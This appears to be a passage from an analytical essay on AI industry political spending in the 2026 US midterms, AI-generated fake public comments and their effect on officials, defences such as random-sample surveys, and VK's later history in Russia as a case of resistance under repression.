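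AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms, but the general election in November went badly for them. By the next morning, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their overall record looked better only because they had also backed many candidates who were certain to win, White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

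Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the AI groups' largest general election bet lost in that state, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

That is too simple. White's totals combine two industries, and The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so most of the money spent on losing candidates probably served the cryptocurrency industry. Democrats also won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres helped to shape some important races, but voters had many other things to be angry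 about.

The results do show that a concentrated interest can't simply buy an election once the public cares about the issue. A company can pay for any number of advertisements, but wealth doesn't give anyone extra votes. Voting is also an unusually easy way to resist, because the state pays for the polling stations, sets the date and keeps each person's choice secret.

The industry could easily spend more next time, though, since $250 million is a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies invest in data centres. The side that favoured regulation also included more than a dispersed public. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, so voters who wanted stricter rules were partly relying on one large AI company to oppose the others.

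### When letters cost nothing

Governments often invite the public to comment on a proposed rule. Writing a good comment used to take hours, so people who cared only a little didn't bother. AI removes most of that effort. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's building plans and charges £45 for a letter that would once have needed a planning consultant.

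AI agents that write letters to officials help people who couldn't otherwise take part, but they also change what officials can learn from a letter. Suppose a proposal would seriously harm 1,000 people in a city, and another 20,000 mildly dislike it. If writing a letter takes an afternoon, perhaps only the 1,000 write, and officials can infer that each writer has a serious problem. If an AI agent writes the letter in seconds, all 21,000 may send one. Officials then learn how many people object but not how strongly, because fewer than one letter in twenty comes from someone the proposal would seriously harm.

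They could respond by giving each letter less weight, in which case easier participation would give no one more influence. Everyone who cares deeply would have to do something more demanding to stand out, such as attend a hearing in person.

### How to imitate a crowd

Concentrated interests can also write the letters themselves, and they began doing so without AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to it. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software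 to send 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases, but AI makes each one different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for poor people. They made up more than half of the comments on the official website until he told the government and asked it to remove them. Volunteers did no better than guessing when he asked them to tell a sample of the AI's comments from human ones.

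Elected politicians have the same trouble. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a 2020 model. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to answer the AI's emails than the students'. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

In Southern California, an AI-assisted campaign may have changed a government decision. In June 2025 the region's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to phase out gas heaters, and its board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not sent anything. Nobody knows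 how many of the comments were genuine, or whether the board would have voted differently without them.

Fake letters can help a company even when officials don't believe them. Suppose the company behind the proposal in the earlier example sends 50,000 invented letters of support. Officials who trust them will think 70% of the public is in favour. Officials who suspect fraud may stop reading letters altogether, which removes the easiest way for ordinary people to reach them. The company loses little in that case, because its lobbyists can still ask for a meeting.

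Some defences work even when officials can't tell real letters from fake ones. American agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them, so one well-researched objection can matter more than a million identical ones, and AI can help a small group write it. Officials can also survey a thousand residents chosen at random, though this works only if whoever runs the survey wants an honest answer. A would-be hegemon can't get into the sample by inventing people, and residents don't need to organise to be heard.

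### Opponents who obey the law

In all the American disputes, the sides mostly accepted the outcome. When the Senate voted 99 to 1, the AI companies went back to lobbying. People who cancelled a subscription or spoke against a data centre had little reason to fear prison. These victories are good evidence about whether the public can get protective laws passed while elections and courts still work, which is when most measures against a would-be hegemon would have to start. But we can't infer much from them about how the same people would act against someone who ignored the vote and punished people for how they voted.

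VK's later history is a better guide to that situation. The protests of December 2011 did not overturn the election. Six months later, the Russian parliament raised the maximum fine for individuals who broke the rules on demonstrations to 300,000 roubles, then about $9,000. In 2014 Durov left VK and the country, saying he had refused to give the security service data about the organisers of protest groups in Ukraine. That September a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, took full ownership of the network, including its records of who had joined which group.
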